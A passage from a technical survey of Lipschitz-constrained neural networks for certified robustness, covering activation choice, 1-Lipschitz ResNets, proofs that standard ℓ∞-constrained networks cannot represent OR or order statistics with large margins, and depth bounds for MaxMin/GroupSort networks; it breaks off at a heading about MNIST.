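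Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues (2022), in *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks*, proved a related result that covers ℓ∞ directly. It applies to piecewise linear activations, such as ReLU, that have slope 1 on a single interval and are strictly flatter elsewhere. A constrained network with such an activation computes a piecewise linear function in which at most one piece has a gradient of size 1. This rules out |x|, which has two such pieces, and the triangular hat function. It also rules out some monotonic functions, such as ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1), which is flat in the middle and has slope 1 on both sides. The theorem of Anil and colleagues does not apply to that function because its gradient is zero on the flat part.

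### Attenuation in trained networks

The theorem of Anil and colleagues concerns functions with full slope almost everywhere, but a classifier needs steep scores only between the classes. The theorem therefore does not settle whether attenuation matters in practice. Their experiments suggest that it does, though all of them used the ℓ2 constraint.

They first gave the networks a task whose best solution is known. Each network had to maximize the amount by which its average output on one probability distribution exceeded its average on another. They chose distributions for which a 1-Lipschitz function can achieve a difference of at most 1, and only a cone of slope 1 achieves it. In 128 dimensions, ReLU networks reached 0.51 with 3 layers and 0.60 with 7. In 512 dimensions, they reached 0.46 and 0.49. Networks that fully sort their activations reached 1.00 in every case, so neither the task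 nor the weight constraint kept the ReLU networks from reaching 1.

Anil and colleagues also trained ReLU classifiers on MNIST with an enforced Lipschitz constant of 10, though the largest slope they observed at the training images was closer to 8. In an unconstrained network, hardly any unit was positive on more than 40% of the images. Tighter constraints made units positive more often, and in the most extreme case about 10% of them were positive on every image, which makes them linear on the data. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on what the networks could represent is unclear, but the theorem would lead one to expect units to be positive more often.

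### Replacing the activation

If monotonicity causes the failure, a non-monotonic activation should remove it. With |x| as the activation, a single hidden unit with weight 1 computes |x| exactly. The activation's slope is 1 or −1, so it preserves the size of the gradient. The interval argument no longer applies, because multiplying slopes by −1 can turn the interval from 0 to 1 into the interval from −1 to 1.

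With the absolute value, depth helps too. Neumayer and colleagues chain the activations |x| − 1/2, |x| − 1/4, |x| − 1/8 and so on, with all weights equal to 1. Each layer folds the graph and doubles the number of linear pieces, so ten layers give 1,024 pieces, each with slope 1 or −1. A ReLU network under the same constraint could produce this zigzag only with slopes below 0.001.

They then asked how complicated an activation needs to be. In one dimension, they proved that every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function is a composition of 1-Lipschitz functions with at most three linear pieces each. The proof splits a complicated function at a suitable breakpoint. Suppose the function reaches its highest value so far at a point a. One function follows it up to a and then rises with slope 1. A second function leaves values up to that height unchanged and applies the rest of the original function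 to values above it. Both have fewer pieces than the original, so the splitting can continue. If no suitable breakpoint exists, reflecting part of the function creates one.

The composition is a network with one unit per layer and weights of 1. Joining samples of a 1-Lipschitz function with straight lines never produces a slope steeper than 1, so such networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded interval. With a single input, the failure therefore comes entirely from the choice of activation.

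Neumayer and colleagues proved that, for several inputs, constrained networks with three-piece activations can approximate any function that constrained networks with arbitrary 1-Lipschitz coordinate-wise activations can. They left open whether these networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. For the ℓ∞ norm, Zhang and colleagues later proved that they cannot, even with two inputs.

The maximum of two numbers shows where the trouble starts:

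max(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 + x_2)/2 + |x_1 − x_2|/2.

Each term on its own satisfies the limit on row sums, but adding them requires an output row of (1, 1), which exceeds the limit, so the constrained version gives only half the maximum. That is twice what the earlier ReLU construction gave, but a better activation cannot remove the factor of one half that the addition introduces. Under the ℓ2 norm, the rotation described in the previous section avoids this factor.

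### Keeping ReLU and changing the layer

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, showed that ReLU is no obstacle under the ℓ2 norm if the layers have a different form. A residual network, or ResNet, adds the input of each layer to what the layer computes from it. Their layers are

x ↦ x − τ Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with ‖W‖2 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2.

The layer's Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is at most 1, because the layer is a step of gradient descent on a convex function, and a step of this size never moves two points further apart in Euclidean distance. Adding the constants of the two branches would give a looser bound of up to 3.

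With one input, W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|. Subtracting twice the activation turns the slopes 0 and 1 into 1 and −1, so a monotonic activation produces the fold that a standard network cannot. With two inputs and the single row W = (−1, 1)/√2, the layer outputs

(x_1 + ReLU(x_2 − x_1), x_2 − ReLU(x_2 − x_1)) = (max(x_1, x_2), min(x_1, x_2)).

Anil and colleagues proved that a family of 1-Lipschitz functions on a closed and bounded region can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on that region if it satisfies two conditions. The family must contain the pointwise maximum and minimum of any two of its members. And for any two points, it must contain a function that takes any pair of values the Lipschitz condition allows there. Murari and colleagues verified both conditions for their ResNets with unlimited width and depth, which makes these networks universal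 approximators of 1-Lipschitz functions.

The first theorem leaves the initial affine map unconstrained and requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz, which is hard to enforce. Existing implementations limit the norm of the initial map to 1, and the theorem does not establish density for them. A second theorem gives explicit constraints for every part of the network. Its networks have affine maps between the residual layers and need only d + 3 units per layer for d inputs.

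Both theorems are for the ℓ2 norm. Every single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞ is also 1-Lipschitz under ℓ2, because ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖2. These ResNets can therefore approximate all of those functions. But their weights guarantee only that the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is at most √d, so the certificate still loses a factor of √d in the conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞.

The residual layers are also not generally 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞. With three inputs, W = (1, 1, 1)/√3, b = 0 and τ = 2, the active layer subtracts two thirds of the sum of the inputs from each coordinate. Each absolute row sum is 1/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 5/3, and this sum approaches 3 as the number of inputs grows. The layer that outputs a maximum and a minimum is an exception, since both are 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞. Combining such layers with affine layers whose absolute row sums are at most 1 gives the pairwise version of GroupSort, the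 remedy that Anil and colleagues proposed and proved universal for ℓ∞.

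## The logical OR and the k-th largest input: what no standard Lipschitz network can represent

A standard Lipschitz network with the absolute value as its activation computes |x| exactly, but the matching construction for the maximum of two numbers outputs only half the correct value. Zhang and colleagues proved that no choice of activation, width or depth avoids this shortfall, and that it gets worse as the number of inputs grows. Their proof uses Boolean inputs, with OR as the main example.

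### What the best classifier achieves

Any two distinct Boolean inputs are exactly 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so if their labels differ, no classifier can have a robust radius above 1/2 at both.

A nearest-neighbour classifier reaches this limit on any Boolean dataset. It stores the examples and gives class k the score

f_k(x) = −(the smallest ℓ∞ distance from x to a stored example of class k).

Moving the input by s changes its distance to any fixed point by at most s, so the smallest of several such distances also changes by at most s. Both scores are therefore 1-Lipschitz. At a stored example, the correct class has score 0 and the other class has score −1, so the margin is 1 and the certified radius is 1/2.

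The scores f_1 = max x_i and f_0 = 1 − max x_i represent OR without storing anything, and both are 1-Lipschitz. On Boolean inputs, one score is 1 and the other is 0, so the certified radius is again 1/2, whatever the number of inputs.

### A limit on several changes at once

The Lipschitz condition limits how much a function can change between two inputs. A standard Lipschitz network also satisfies a stricter condition, which limits the total change over several pairs of inputs.

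Consider a single unit f(x) = σ(w_1x_1 + … + w_dx_d + b), where the absolute weights sum to at most 1 and σ is 1-Lipschitz. Take n pairs of inputs, (u⁽¹⁾, v⁽¹⁾) to (u⁽ⁿ⁾, v⁽ⁿ⁾). For each coordinate j, let T_j be the total amount by which that coordinate differs, summed over the pairs. The lemma of Zhang and colleagues is

|f(u⁽¹⁾) − f(v⁽¹⁾)| + … + |f(u⁽ⁿ⁾) − f(v⁽ⁿ⁾)| ≤ max_j T_j.

The proof takes three steps.

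1. For one pair, the bias cancels and σ cannot enlarge the difference, so |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ Σ_j |w_j| · |u_j − v_j|.
2. Adding this up over all the pairs gives a total of at most Σ_j |w_j| T_j.
3. Because the absolute weights sum to at most 1, this weighted sum cannot exceed the largest T_j.

The rule also holds for deep networks. After the first layer, the total change of every unit is at most max_j T_j. These units are the inputs to the second layer, so the same limit holds for its units and, by induction, for every later layer, including the output. The limit doesn't depend on depth or width. The activations can be any 1-Lipschitz functions, monotonic or not, and can differ from unit to unit.

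With a single pair, the lemma reduces to the ordinary Lipschitz condition. With several pairs it is stronger, and some 1-Lipschitz functions violate it.

### OR with two inputs and with d inputs

With two inputs, compare (1, 0) with (0, 0) and (0, 1) with (0, 0). Each coordinate differs in only one of the two pairs, so T_1 = T_2 = 1 and every output f of a standard Lipschitz network satisfies

|f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)| + |f(0, 1) − f(0, 0)| ≤ 1.

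OR changes by 1 in both pairs, for a total of 2. A network cannot match both changes. Its output can change by 1 with the first input and not at all with the second, as f = x_1 does, or by 1/2 with each, as the average does.

With d binary variables, compare the all-zero vector with each of the d vectors that contain a single 1. Each coordinate again differs in only one pair, so the d changes in f sum to at most 1, and at least one of them is at most 1/d. For OR, all d changes equal 1.

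A classifier has two scores, and the lemma applies to each. The changes in the gap f_1 − f_0 over the d pairs therefore sum to at most 2, so in at least one pair the gap changes by at most 2/d. If the network classifies both inputs of that pair correctly, the gap is negative at the all-zero input and positive at the other one. The two margins then sum to at most 2/d, so the smaller is at most 1/d. Dividing by 2 gives the certified radius:

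radius ≤ 1/(2d).

For two inputs this is 1/4, half of what the best classifier achieves. For 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, it is 0.00064, or about a sixth of a grey level.

A finer certificate would not improve the bound on the certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, certify ℓ2 robustness by bounding the difference between two scores, using the difference between the corresponding rows of the last weight matrix. The ℓ∞ version would divide |f_1 − f_0| by S, the sum of the absolute differences between the two rows. S is at most 2, so this certificate is never worse than the usual one and sometimes better. But (f_1 − f_0)/S is the output of a standard Lipschitz network, so its d changes sum to at most 1. In some pair its two absolute values therefore sum to at most 1/d, so the smaller one, which is the certified radius, is again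 at most 1/(2d).

### All symmetric Boolean functions

Zhang and colleagues proved the same limit for every nonconstant symmetric Boolean function. For each, there is a Boolean dataset on which no standard Lipschitz network certifies a radius above 1/(2d) at every input.

A symmetric function depends only on the number of ones, so its value must change between q and q + 1 ones for some q. The proof uses all pairs of inputs in which switching on a single coordinate raises the count from q to q + 1. By symmetry, each coordinate switches in exactly 1/d of the pairs. The average change in f over these pairs is therefore at most 1/d, and the rest of the argument is the same as for OR.

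The majority of three binary inputs changes value when the number of ones goes from one to two. Three input vectors have two ones, and changing either 1 to 0 leaves a single 1. This gives six pairs of vectors, and each coordinate changes in two of them. The changes in f across the six pairs sum to at most 2, so they average at most 1/3 and the certified radius is at most 1/6.

This limit cannot be improved, because a small network reaches 1/(2d) for every symmetric function. Zhang and colleagues give a one-layer version, but a two-layer version is slightly easier to follow. A single hidden unit averages the inputs, so an input with k ones gives k/d. At k/d, the unit's activation equals 1/(2d) if the function is 1 for k ones and −1/(2d) if it is 0, and the activation is linear between these points. Neighbouring values differ by at most 1/d over a distance of 1/d, so the slope never exceeds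 1. The output layer uses the activation's value as the score for class 1 and its negative as the score for class 0, so the margin is 1/d at every Boolean input.

The dataset in the proof can be very large. For OR it has only the d + 1 inputs used above, but for the majority of 784 inputs it contains every input with 391 or 392 ones, more than 10^234 in total. No real training set is that large, so Zhang and colleagues also proved a version that needs at most d + 1 inputs, in which the limit is 1/d instead of 1/(2d). This version uses one input whose label changes when a single bit changes, together with all its neighbours that have the other label. For the majority of 784 inputs, 393 inputs are enough: one with 392 ones, and the 392 inputs obtained by switching off one of them.

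The argument with neighbours doesn't need symmetry. If changing any one of s coordinates of some input flips its label, the s changes in f sum to at most 1, so the certified radius is at most 1/(2s). A label that depends only on the first coordinate has s = 1, and the network f = x_1 certifies the full 1/2. An OR of ten of the 784 coordinates has s = 10 and a limit of 1/20. The limit is lowest when s = d, where it is 1/(2d).

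All these limits concern the worst input in a dataset, and a network could still certify most of the others. For OR this is easy: a network that always predicts 1 is wrong only at the all-zero input. For parity it is impossible. Half of all Boolean inputs have an odd number of ones, and changing any coordinate flips the label. A pair of neighbours that are both correctly certified at ε requires the gap f_1 − f_0 to change by at least 4ε, whereas its average change over all pairs of neighbours is at most 2/d. At most a share 1/(2εd) of the pairs can therefore have both inputs certified, from which it follows that

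certified accuracy at ε ≤ 1/2 + 1/(4εd).

With 784 inputs and ε = 0.1, this is 50.3%. A constant prediction gets 50%, and the nearest-neighbour classifier gets 100%.

### The k-th largest input

On Boolean inputs, the order statistic x_(k) is a symmetric Boolean function, so the same argument gives a limit on how well a network can approximate x_(k) as a continuous function.

Take the pairs that lead from k − 1 ones to k ones. In each of them x_(k) rises from 0 to 1, while in at least one of them a standard Lipschitz network f changes by at most 1/d. The errors of f at the two ends of that pair must sum to at least 1 − 1/d. For every k and every standard Lipschitz network with at least two inputs, there is therefore a point in [0, 1]^d where

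|f(x) − x_(k)| ≥ 1/2 − 1/(2d).

The constant function 1/2 has a worst-case error of 1/2. No standard Lipschitz network can do better than 0.25 with two inputs, 0.45 with ten or 0.4994 with 784. Zhang and colleagues also show that an affine function already achieves the smallest possible error. For the maximum, it is

f(x) = 1/2 + (x_1 + … + x_d − 1/2)/d.

With two inputs this is 1/4 plus the average, which is off by 1/4 at all four corners of the square. Hidden layers and activations do not reduce the worst-case error for these functions.

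The worst case may be rare, however. Zhang and colleagues show that there is always a cube inside [0, 1]^d, with sides of at least 1/10, throughout which the error is at least 1/20. But a cube with sides of 1/10 has a volume of only 10^(−d), which is tiny in high dimensions. If the 784 coordinates are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, their maximum exceeds 0.99 about 99.96% of the time, so the constant 1 approximates it closely for almost all such inputs. Whether the theorem matters for a given task depends on whether the data include sparse inputs like those in the proof, where a single coordinate determines the answer.

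### Why a better activation is not enough

Every standard Lipschitz network that approximates max(x_1, x_2) has an error of at least 1/4 at some input, whatever its coordinate-wise activations. For the ℓ∞ norm, this settles the question Neumayer and colleagues left open about functions of several inputs.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the weighted sums. Gradient attenuation cannot fully explain it, because the theorem also applies to networks that avoid attenuation by using the absolute value.

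The network for half the maximum loses slope when its output unit averages its two hidden units. The hidden units compute (x_1 + x_2)/2 and |x_1 − x_2|/2. When x_1 is the larger input, their gradients are (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, −1/2). The absolute entries of each sum to 1, the most the Lipschitz condition allows. The average of the two gradients is (1/2, 0), whose absolute entries sum to only 1/2 because the second entries cancel.

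Under the ℓ2 norm, a rotation can compute both the sum and the difference of two inputs without shrinking any gradient. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a weight matrix preserves the size of every gradient only if each row's absolute weights sum to 1 and no two rows use the same input. Such a layer can compute the sum of two inputs or their difference, but computing their maximum requires both.

Standard Lipschitz networks therefore fail the condition about maxima and minima, one of the two that Anil and colleagues gave for universal approximation. They can compute each of x_1 and x_2, but not the larger of the two.

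The negative result applies only to the ℓ∞ norm. For ordinary layers constrained in the ℓ2 norm, Zhang and colleagues describe universality as an open problem, even with an activation that outputs pairwise maxima and minima. Brau and colleagues write that the known universality results are all for functions with one output. This restriction matters little for the ℓ∞ norm, because a function with several outputs is 1-Lipschitz exactly when each output is, and single-output networks can run in parallel without exceeding the limit on row sums.

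### A robust network with a tiny certificate

A short derivation, which is not from Zhang and colleagues, shows that standard Lipschitz networks can be robust on OR despite the theorem.

The identity

|a + b|/2 + |a − b|/2 = max(|a|, |b|)

holds for all real numbers a and b. A hidden layer with the rows (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, −1/2) and the absolute value as its activation computes the two terms on the left. The limit on row sums then allows the next layer to average them but not to add them, so the result is max(|a|, |b|)/2.

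Suppose that d is a power of 2. We apply this step to pairs of inputs, then to pairs of the results, and so on. Each round halves the output, and after log₂ d rounds the network has computed

s(x) = ‖x‖∞/d.

If the score for class 1 is s − 1/(2d) and the score for class 0 is 1/(2d) − s, the network predicts 1 exactly when ‖x‖∞ is above 1/2, which is correct for OR. To change the prediction at the all-zero input, an attacker must raise some coordinate to at least 1/2. At any other Boolean input, the attacker must lower every 1 to 1/2 or less. The true robust radius is therefore 1/2 at every Boolean input, the largest any classifier can have.

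The scores differ by 1/d at every Boolean input, so the margin certificate gives a radius of 1/(2d). With four inputs, for example, x = (0, 1, 0, 0) produces 1/2 and 0 after the first round and 1/4 after the second. The scores are 1/8 and −1/8, so the margin is 1/4 and the certified radius is 1/8, while the true radius is 1/2. With 1,024 inputs, the certified radius is about 0.0005 and the true radius is still 1/2.

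The gap arises because the certificate uses too large a Lipschitz constant. Each layer has constant 1, so the layer-by-layer bound for the network is also 1. But s changes by at most 1/d per unit of input change, so the true constant is 1/d. With L = 1/d, the certificate gives (1/d)/(2/d) = 1/2, which is the correct value.

The limits on the weights do not restrict which predictions a network can make. Any ordinary ReLU classifier becomes a standard Lipschitz network if we divide each weight matrix by a constant large enough to bring its row sums down to at most 1 and shrink the biases to match. Because ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x) for positive c, this multiplies all the scores by the same positive factor and leaves every prediction and every true robust radius unchanged. The theorem limits the size of the margin, and hence what the layer-by-layer bound can certify.

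*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves that, for any decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce, some choice of scores with the same boundary makes Lipschitz-based certification tight. For OR, max x_i and 1 − max x_i are such scores. No standard Lipschitz network can compute them, so the limitation comes from the networks rather than from the Lipschitz certificate.

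Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this restriction. They expect that the theorem would probably not apply to networks whose Lipschitz constant comes from a more careful bound than the product over layers, but that certification would be slower. The true constant is easy to find in the example because we know what the network computes, but it is hard to find for a trained network, and the constraints on the layers were meant to avoid having to find it.

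### From Boolean data to images

Lack of class separation is not the obstacle on real images, just as it is not on Boolean data. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports findings on four image datasets that are similar to the measurements by Huster and colleagues. But an image can be closer to an image of another class than to any other image of its own class, which *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls misalignment. A nearest-neighbour classifier then misclassifies it.

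It is less clear whether the obstacle carries over to real data. Zhang and colleagues consider it unsurprising that standard Lipschitz networks do badly on such data, even on MNIST, whose images are close to Boolean inputs because almost all pixels are black or white. They cite Tsuzuku and colleagues as evidence of the poor performance.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a small convolutional ReLU network while adding a multiple of its estimated Lipschitz constant to the scores of all the wrong classes, to encourage larger certified radii. The median certified ℓ2 radius rose from 0.012 with ordinary training to 1.02. Dividing by 28, the square root of the number of pixels, gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.036. Kolter and Wong used the same architecture with a different certification method and reported robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of examples.

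Tsuzuku and colleagues accept that their method is inferior under the ℓ∞ norm and say that it mainly targets ℓ2. They bounded the layers in the ℓ2 norm and never limited the absolute row sums, so the 0.036 reflects the loss from converting between norms and does not test the theorem. The underfitting that Huster and colleagues saw on MNIST is closer to a test, because they penalised the norms that the theorem concerns. But they used ReLU, so the limits of monotonic activations could also explain their result.

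Because the lemma holds for any inputs, we can use it to judge how closely a dataset resembles OR. Suppose a standard Lipschitz network separates two classes, and we pair images of the first class with images of the second in any way. For each pixel, we average the absolute difference over the pairs. By the same steps as for OR, any radius that the network certifies at all of these images is at most half the largest average. For OR, each coordinate differs in one of the d pairs, so the largest average is 1/d and the radius is at most 1/(2d).

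Images of different classes usually differ in many pixels. If the images in each pair differ fully, black against white, in r of the d pixels, and these differences are spread evenly over the image, the limit is r/(2d). With r = 100 and d = 784, the limit is 0.064, which would rule out certification at ε = 0.1 but is a hundred times the limit for OR. If the differences cluster in the middle of the image, and some pixel differs fully in half of the pairs, the limit from that pairing is at least 0.25. Other pairings may give a lower limit, so a high limit from one pairing does not show that the task is easy.

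Image resolution matters less than one might expect from the factor 1/(2d), because replacing every pixel with a block of four identical ones multiplies both r and d by four and leaves r/(2d) unchanged. The limit is severe for tasks in which a small change in any one of many places can decide the label.

Such tasks may also arise inside a network, even if the input images don't resemble the Boolean datasets. The layers after any hidden layer form a standard Lipschitz network whose inputs are the hidden units. Suppose n hidden units detect the same feature at different positions, each rising from 0 to 1 when the feature is present. To respond to the feature wherever it occurs, later layers must compute an OR of these n units, but for at least one position their response is at most 1/n. Ordinary image networks often compute this OR with max-pooling, a layer that outputs the largest value in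 each region. Max-pooling is 1-Lipschitz under the ℓ∞ norm, but the definition of a standard Lipschitz network excludes it because it compares coordinates.

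## Networks of pairwise maxima and minima: expressive only when deep

No coordinate-wise activation can overcome the limits of a standard Lipschitz network, so the obvious change is to let the activation compare coordinates. Anil and colleagues proposed GroupSort, which divides the outputs of an affine layer into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, they call it MaxMin because it replaces each pair with its maximum and minimum. FullSort sorts the whole layer.

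Suppose an affine layer outputs (0.3, 0.8, −0.2, 0.5). MaxMin turns this into (0.8, 0.3, 0.5, −0.2), and FullSort turns it into (0.8, 0.5, 0.3, −0.2).

Sorting is 1-Lipschitz under the ℓ∞ norm. Let x_(k) be the k-th largest number. If no number moves by more than ε, the k largest numbers all remain at least x_(k) − ε, so the k-th largest falls by at most ε. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that it rises by at most ε. Sorting also does not attenuate gradients, because it only rearranges their entries.

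MaxMin computes the maximum and the absolute value, the two functions that caused difficulty earlier, at full slope and without averaging. The maximum of x_1 and x_2 is MaxMin's first output on the pair (x_1, x_2). For the absolute value, the affine layer produces (x, −x), MaxMin returns (|x|, −|x|), and the next layer selects the first entry with a weight of 1.

### The universality theorem

Anil and colleagues proved that MaxMin networks whose weight matrices have absolute row sums of at most 1 can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded region, if width and depth are unlimited. They did so by showing that these networks meet the two conditions for universal approximation described earlier.

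The first condition is that, for any two points x and y and any two values that differ by at most ‖x − y‖∞, some network takes those values at x and y. A linear function of the coordinate in which x and y differ most fits both values with a slope of at most 1.

The second condition is that the networks form a lattice, meaning that the pointwise maximum and minimum of any two are also networks of this kind. To compute max(f, g), we run the networks for f and g side by side, apply MaxMin to their two outputs and select the larger. Combining their weight matrices this way leaves every row sum unchanged. If one network is shallower, extra MaxMin layers can carry its values forward, because sorting a sorted pair leaves it unchanged.

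These conditions are enough by a variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. Let g be the target function and ε the permitted error.

1. Fix a point x. For every other point y, choose a network f_y that equals g at both x and y. By continuity, f_y stays below g + ε near y.
2. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the region. The minimum of the corresponding networks is below g + ε everywhere and still equals g at x.
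3. Near x, this minimum is above g − ε. Repeat the construction for other points x until finitely many such neighbourhoods cover the region, and take the maximum of the minima. The result is within ε of g everywhere.

The approximation is therefore a maximum of minima of very simple functions.

### The same activation under the ℓ2 norm

The step that places two networks side by side depends on the ℓ∞ norm. Under the ℓ2 norm, stacking two matrices can raise the largest singular value. For example, the matrix (1) has norm 1, but stacking two copies of it vertically gives a matrix with norm √2.

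Anil and colleagues avoid this limitation for single-output functions by mixing constraints. Each row of the first weight matrix has a Euclidean length of at most 1, and each row of the later matrices has absolute weights summing to at most 1. These networks can approximate every single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz under ℓ2. The narrower ResNets of Murari and colleagues use a similar relaxation, in which each component of a hidden layer must be 1-Lipschitz but the layer as a whole need not be. The open problem mentioned earlier is whether networks are universal when every weight matrix must instead have a largest singular value of at most 1. In their experiments, Anil and colleagues found no 1-Lipschitz function that such networks failed to approximate.

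These ℓ2 networks can compute the same functions with MaxMin as with the absolute value. Rotating a pair by 45 degrees turns absolute values into maxima and minima, as shown earlier. In the other direction, MaxMin turns (x/√2, −x/√2) into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and an output row of (1/√2, −1/√2) recovers |x|. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the rotation exceeds the limit on row sums. MaxMin networks under this norm can compute every function that absolute-value networks can, and also max(x_1, x_2), which absolute-value networks cannot.

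Depth seems to help under the ℓ2 norm too, although no theorem shows that it is necessary. In the earlier cone experiment, where the best possible score is 1, MaxMin networks with 3 layers reached 0.87 in 128 dimensions and 0.72 in 512. With 7 layers they reached 0.95 and 0.88.

### Depth and group size

The universality proof sets no limit on depth. Tanielian and Biau, in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020), studied depth using piecewise linear functions. Any continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of minima of its affine pieces. If the function is 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞, the absolute weights of each piece sum to at most 1, so one constrained layer can compute all the pieces. Layers of MaxMin pairs then find the minima and their maximum by comparing values two at a time, and the number of layers needed grows with the logarithm of the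 number of values compared. For unconstrained ReLU networks, Tanielian and Biau cite a bound of about log₂(d + 1) layers, regardless of the number of pieces.

In *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019), Cohen, Huster and Cohen asked whether Lipschitz networks of some fixed depth could be universal approximators, as ordinary two-layer networks are. Three affine layers separated by two FullSort activations are enough, as the following construction shows.

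The first layer computes all the affine functions and adds a different large constant to each group, so that the groups' values fall in separate ranges. The first sort then puts each group's minimum at a known position. The second layer selects these minima and subtracts the constants. The second sort puts the largest minimum first, and the third layer selects it.

The same trick with constants lets a FullSort layer reproduce a MaxMin layer of the same width. Reproducing a FullSort layer with MaxMin takes many layers, because MaxMin can sort a whole layer only by repeatedly swapping pairs. Anil and colleagues describe the two activations as equally expressive, but this is true only if depth is not limited.

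### Order statistics need a depth of about log₂ d

Zhang and colleagues extended their limit on the total change in a standard Lipschitz network's output over several pairs of inputs. The maximum of two inputs, which a single MaxMin layer computes, exceeds the limit for standard networks by a factor of 2.

A MaxMin layer at most doubles the limit. Each of its outputs is the larger or smaller of two weighted sums, so for any pair of inputs the output changes by at most the larger of the two sums' changes, and hence by at most their total. Each sum satisfies the previous limit over all the pairs, so the output satisfies twice that limit. A network with M affine layers has M − 1 MaxMin layers between them, so its limit grows by a factor of 2^(M−1).

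The rest of the argument is as before, with 2^(M−1)/d in place of 1/d. For every order statistic, there is therefore a point in [0, 1]^d where

|f(x) − x_(k)| ≥ 1/2 − 2^(M−2)/d.

With M = 4 and d = 784, the error is at least 1/2 − 4/784, or about 0.495, barely below the error of 0.5 that a constant output gives.

By the same steps, the certified radius on a dataset labelled by OR is at most 2^(M−2)/d. The table shows both limits for 784 inputs. The limits in the row for M = 1 also apply to standard Lipschitz networks of any depth.

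| Affine layers M | Error on any order statistic, at least | Certified radius on OR, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.0006 |
| 4 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| 7 | 0.459 | 0.041 |
| 9 | 0.337 | 0.163 |
| 10 | 0.173 | 0.327 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.5 |

A four-layer network can reach the limit for OR. It splits the 784 inputs into 98 groups of eight, finds the maximum of each group in three rounds of MaxMin, and averages the 98 results in its last layer. When a single input switches on, this average rises by 1/98. Its distance from a threshold of 1/196 gives a certified radius of 1/196, or about 0.005. With 11 layers, a network can compute the exact maximum by repeatedly taking pairwise maxima, so the depth bound is tight for the maximum.

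Larger groups weaken the limit, because sorting in groups of G multiplies it by at most G instead of 2. Three sorts in groups of ten can find the maximum of 784 numbers, since the first leaves 79 candidates and the second leaves eight. A four-layer network that sorts in groups of ten can therefore represent OR with the full radius of 1/2.

A MaxMin network can compute order statistics other than the maximum and minimum by implementing a sorting network, a fixed schedule of comparisons that puts any list in order. Each comparison swaps the values in two positions if they are out of order, as a MaxMin pair does. The affine layers rearrange the values between rounds of comparisons, using weight-matrix rows that have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

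Sorting four numbers in descending order requires three rounds of pairwise comparisons. For (0.3, 0.8, −0.2, 0.5), comparing positions 1 and 2 and positions 3 and 4 gives (0.8, 0.3, 0.5, −0.2). Comparing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 changes nothing here, and comparing 2 with 3 gives (0.8, 0.5, 0.3, −0.2).

In 1983, Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi designed a sorting network whose depth is proportional to log d. Zhang and colleagues use it to show that a MaxMin network of this depth can represent every order statistic exactly. This depth matches their lower bound up to a constant factor. However, the constant of proportionality in the 1983 design is very large. Batcher's simpler sorting network needs 55 rounds to sort 1,024 numbers, while finding only the maximum takes ten.

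### Some Boolean functions need a depth of order d

Order statistics are among the easier functions to represent. Zhang and colleagues also proved, by turning the network into a logic circuit, that the depth needed to represent every Boolean function of d inputs grows in proportion to d.

1. A weighted sum whose absolute weights total at most 1 can change by 1 only if every input with a nonzero weight changes by 1. The average of two units, for example, can go from 0 to 1 only if both units do. At these extremes, either unit alone would give the same value as the average.
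2. Any two Boolean inputs are 1 apart, and the network's output must also change by 1 when the label changes. Zhang and colleagues show by induction that only units with a full range of 1 matter. Another network of the same depth and width then represents the same function, with every row of weights either zero or selecting a single input with a weight of 1 or −1.
3. Each unit of this network takes at most two values on the Boolean inputs, and if it takes two, they are 1 apart. Apart from constants and copies, a maximum is then an OR of two inputs and a minimum is an AND. A weight of −1 acts as a NOT. The network is a circuit of two-input gates.
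4. A circuit of depth M with one output needs at most 2^(M+1) − 1 nodes, because each gate has at most two inputs. By a classic counting argument of Claude Shannon, most Boolean functions need on the order of 2^d/d gates, so M must be at least about d − log₂ d.

Shannon's argument works because there are far more functions than small circuits. Ten inputs already allow 2^1,024 different Boolean functions.

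The weights thus give the network no extra power to represent Boolean functions exactly. They can still give it useful approximations, as the averages in the four-layer network for OR do.

A simple construction nearly matches the lower bound. Any Boolean function of d inputs is an OR of at most 2^d terms, each of which is an AND that is true for exactly one input vector. MaxMin layers can compute the ANDs in ⌈log₂ d⌉ rounds and the OR in d more, so d + ⌈log₂ d⌉ + 1 affine layers are enough. For 784 inputs this is 795 layers, while the lower bound is roughly 770.

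The result settles a question about the depth of universal MaxMin networks that Tanielian and Biau, as well as Neumayer and colleagues, had left open. If the depth grows more slowly than d, MaxMin networks cannot approximate all 1-Lipschitz functions. The constraint on the weights increases the depth needed. Every Boolean function extends to a 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function, which an unconstrained ReLU network can represent in about ten layers when d = 784. Networks of ℓ∞-distance neurons avoid the depth requirement while keeping a Lipschitz constant of 1.

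This bound probably matters less in practice than the logarithmic one. Most of the functions behind it need an exponential number of gates, so no network of realistic size could represent them at any depth. OR, majority and parity are much easier. A depth proportional to log d is enough for these and every other symmetric Boolean function, because a sorted input has exactly k ones when x_(k) = 1 and x_(k+1) = 0.

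### Four layers on MNIST

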